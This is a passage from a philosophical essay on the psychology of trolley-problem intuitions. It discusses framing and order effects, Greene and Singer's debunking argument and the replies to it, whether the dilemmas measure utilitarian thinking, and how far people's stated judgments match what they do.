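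Reading two cases together can also hide a difference that people would otherwise notice. Hauser and colleagues used two loop cases that differed mainly in whether hitting the man was a means of saving the five or a side effect. When different people judged each case, 56% accepted the means case and 72% accepted the side-effect case. But among people who judged both in one sitting, only about 6% gave different answers. About 20 weeks later, the researchers asked some people who had judged only one case to judge the other, and 33% accepted the side-effect case but rejected the means case. That figure is inflated because the researchers chose only people whose first answer left room for this result. Still, someone who has just said yes to one case may say yes to the next to be consistent.

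The best-known evidence that wording affects people's choices comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between a plan that would save 200 people and a plan with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain plan. Another group chose between a plan under which 400 people would die and a plan with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain plan. Both groups had the same choice, because saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

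Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz used this idea to challenge the doctrine of doing and allowing. Perhaps we think of someone the agent kills as losing his life, and of someone the agent fails to save as not gaining one. If so, our verdicts might depend on how we describe the victims rather than on a moral difference between killing and letting die.

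Kamm replies with a case in which everybody stands to lose. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who hasn't had an antidote. You are driving five people to hospital to get it, and you can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. All six are healthy, so the five would be losing their lives just as he would, but it still seems wrong to run him over. Kamm adds that wording can't change which acts count as doing harm, because the right comparison is with what would have happened if the agent hadn't intervened. She makes an exception for harms that would have had another sufficient cause.

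The philosopher Camilla Colombo points out that this last claim already assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. That seems right, and tests based on what would have happened without the agent have trouble with cases like the SS officer whose friend would have taken his place. Colombo's own, more modest defence is that our sense of who does harm and who allows it is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible. It works well in ordinary cases and less well in cases that are unusual or leave out important details. Her defence therefore gives us more reason to trust our intuitions about drowning swimmers than about trolley cases, which are unusual almost by design.

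Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinions influence whether they call something doing or allowing. The researchers didn't think this was a special problem for the distinction, because moral opinions also affect judgments about causes and intentions. But this influence could make some arguments circular. If we call a doctor's act "letting die" partly because we approve of it, we can't then defend the act by saying that she only let the patient die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments from 2020 found that moral considerations influence how people classify end-of-life acts in this way.

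This worry is fairly small for the bystander case, since he does harm by turning the trolley according to Foot's, Quinn's, Bennett's and Woollard's tests. It is greater for the cases of the firefighter who moves a net and the doctor who unplugs a respirator, where the tests give different answers and philosophers often choose between them by asking which gives the more natural description.

### The debunking argument

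Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer use psychology to argue that we shouldn't trust the verdict against pushing at all. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People condemn the push because the thought of it sets off an automatic emotional reaction.
2. This reaction responds to things like force and closeness, perhaps because our ancestors faced violence at close range and had no way of killing with switches.
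3. Force and closeness make no moral difference.
4. The verdict against pushing is therefore poor evidence that pushing is wrong.
5. The judgment that it is better to save five people than one comes from reasoning, not from a reaction of this kind.
6. We should therefore trust that judgment and give up the verdict against pushing.

Kamm and the philosopher Selim Berker reply that showing what causes a judgment doesn't show that it is mistaken. Evolution probably also explains why rotten meat disgusts us, but rotten meat is bad for us. Evolution may explain why we care about saving lives, too, so step 5 needs a reason to think this concern is more reliable. Berker also points out that the argument depends little on its scientific premises. The crucial step is 3, which is a moral judgment, and brain scans can't show whether it is true.

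I think step 3 is true, but step 2 leaves out too much. Most people would agree on reflection that muscular force doesn't matter in itself. But support also falls sharply when the agent uses someone's body without any force. We can't assume that this makes no moral difference, because Quinn and the consequentialists disagree about exactly that. The argument therefore gives us reason to discount some of our horror at pushing the heavy man, but not to ignore the verdict.

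Some evidence also casts doubt on the role of emotion. If horror explained the verdicts, one might expect people to object less when the trolley would only injure its victims. But *Cross-cultural differences* found no such effect when it replaced death with an injury that has no lasting consequences, and an earlier experiment got similar results with broken bones and even bruises. Greene's theory doesn't strictly predict that the severity of the harm will matter, so these results neither refute nor support it.

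### Whether the dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking

Step 5 depends on the idea that people who accept the sacrifice are reasoning like utilitarians. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that they usually aren't. Ordinary morality also holds that it is better to save more people and that a serious enough emergency can justify breaking a rule. Someone who would push the heavy man may therefore think this is such an emergency, without believing that we must always produce as much good as possible. They may reject only one rule, rather than every rule that stands in the way of the greater good, as a utilitarian would. Kahane cites research in which people who accepted such sacrifices were no more likely than others to accept lying for the greater good.

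Some of the early experiments also used unsuitable stories. In a brain-scanning study from 2001, Greene and colleagues included a story about murdering an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would approve of. Later researchers tried to fix this by using only stories on which people disagree. But almost everyone condemns the surgeon in Transplant, so this excluded one of the clearest objections to utilitarianism.

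People with psychopathic traits are another problem for this idea, because they accept sacrifices more often than others, and it would be surprising if they cared more about the general good. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway explains that researchers have tested this by adding stories in which harming someone doesn't lead to a better outcome. Someone who accepts harm only when it does more good is paying attention to outcomes, while someone who accepts it either way just doesn't mind harming people. People with psychopathic traits turn out to care less than average about both avoiding harm and producing good outcomes.

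In the same symposium, Kahane also questions what people who accept the sacrifice are thinking hard about. Everyone knows that five is more than one, so it can't be the arithmetic. If they are just trying to overcome a strong feeling that pushing is wrong, their effort doesn't show that they ought to overcome it, since a selfish man might need a similar effort to walk away from a train wreck without helping.

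These objections show that a judge can't assume the people who would push are the ones who have reasoned properly. They don't show that the verdict against pushing can be trusted.

### Judging, choosing and acting

People sometimes say they would do things that they don't think are permissible, so asking what they would do isn't a reliable way to find out what they think is right. *Cross-cultural differences* describes a 2015 experiment in which 85% of participants said they would sacrifice one person to save five, but only 65% thought it permissible. In another experiment, from 2012, 52.5% said they would act, while 65.7% thought that acting would be wrong. The 2012 figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have been willing to do something they considered wrong.

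People's answers to trolley dilemmas aren't a reliable guide to what they do. In 2018 the psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues showed participants two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse actually got a shock.) About 84% pressed the button, while about 66% of another group, who only imagined the situation, said they would. Participants' answers to ordinary trolley dilemmas didn't predict whether they would press it.

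Shocking a mouse is very different from killing a person, and ethical limits on research prevent anyone from running the experiment with people on the track. But the result matters less to someone judging what is right or wrong than to a psychologist. A person may freeze at the switch, or push someone in a panic, and still be right about whether the act was permissible.

### Checking a verdict

Suppose someone is sure that it is wrong to push the heavy man off the bridge. To find out whether the use of force is influencing her, she can imagine Kamm's version, in which pressing a button tips him off. The estimates from McHugh and colleagues suggest that about 8% of people would change their minds. If pressing the button still seems wrong, her objection doesn't depend on the shove, and she can ask whether she objects to the use of his body. She can then hold her verdict with some confidence,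 but she can't assume that every reasonable person accepts it.

The verdict on Transplant seems safer, because so few people reject it. The case has its own distractions, since surgery is bloody and doctors have special duties to their patients. But even if a stranger could take the young man's organs painlessly by remote control, I doubt that many more people would approve.

She should be less sure about Bystander. Most people in most surveys would turn the trolley, but about half of the Chinese participants in one study would not. Even philosophers' answers to trolley cases can depend on what they read first. It would help to judge the case before thinking about the footbridge, and again some weeks later. If her answer changes, she has a reason to take Thomson's doubts about the bystander seriously.

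Intuitions about Loop, and about the cases with extra levers and tractors, deserve the least weight, because people disagree about them and their answers seem to depend on which other cases they have just considered. This weakens Thomson's use of Loop to argue that the wrongness of using people can't be what rules out Transplant. Someone who is much surer about Transplant than about Loop can reasonably keep Quinn's explanation and set aside their intuition about Loop.
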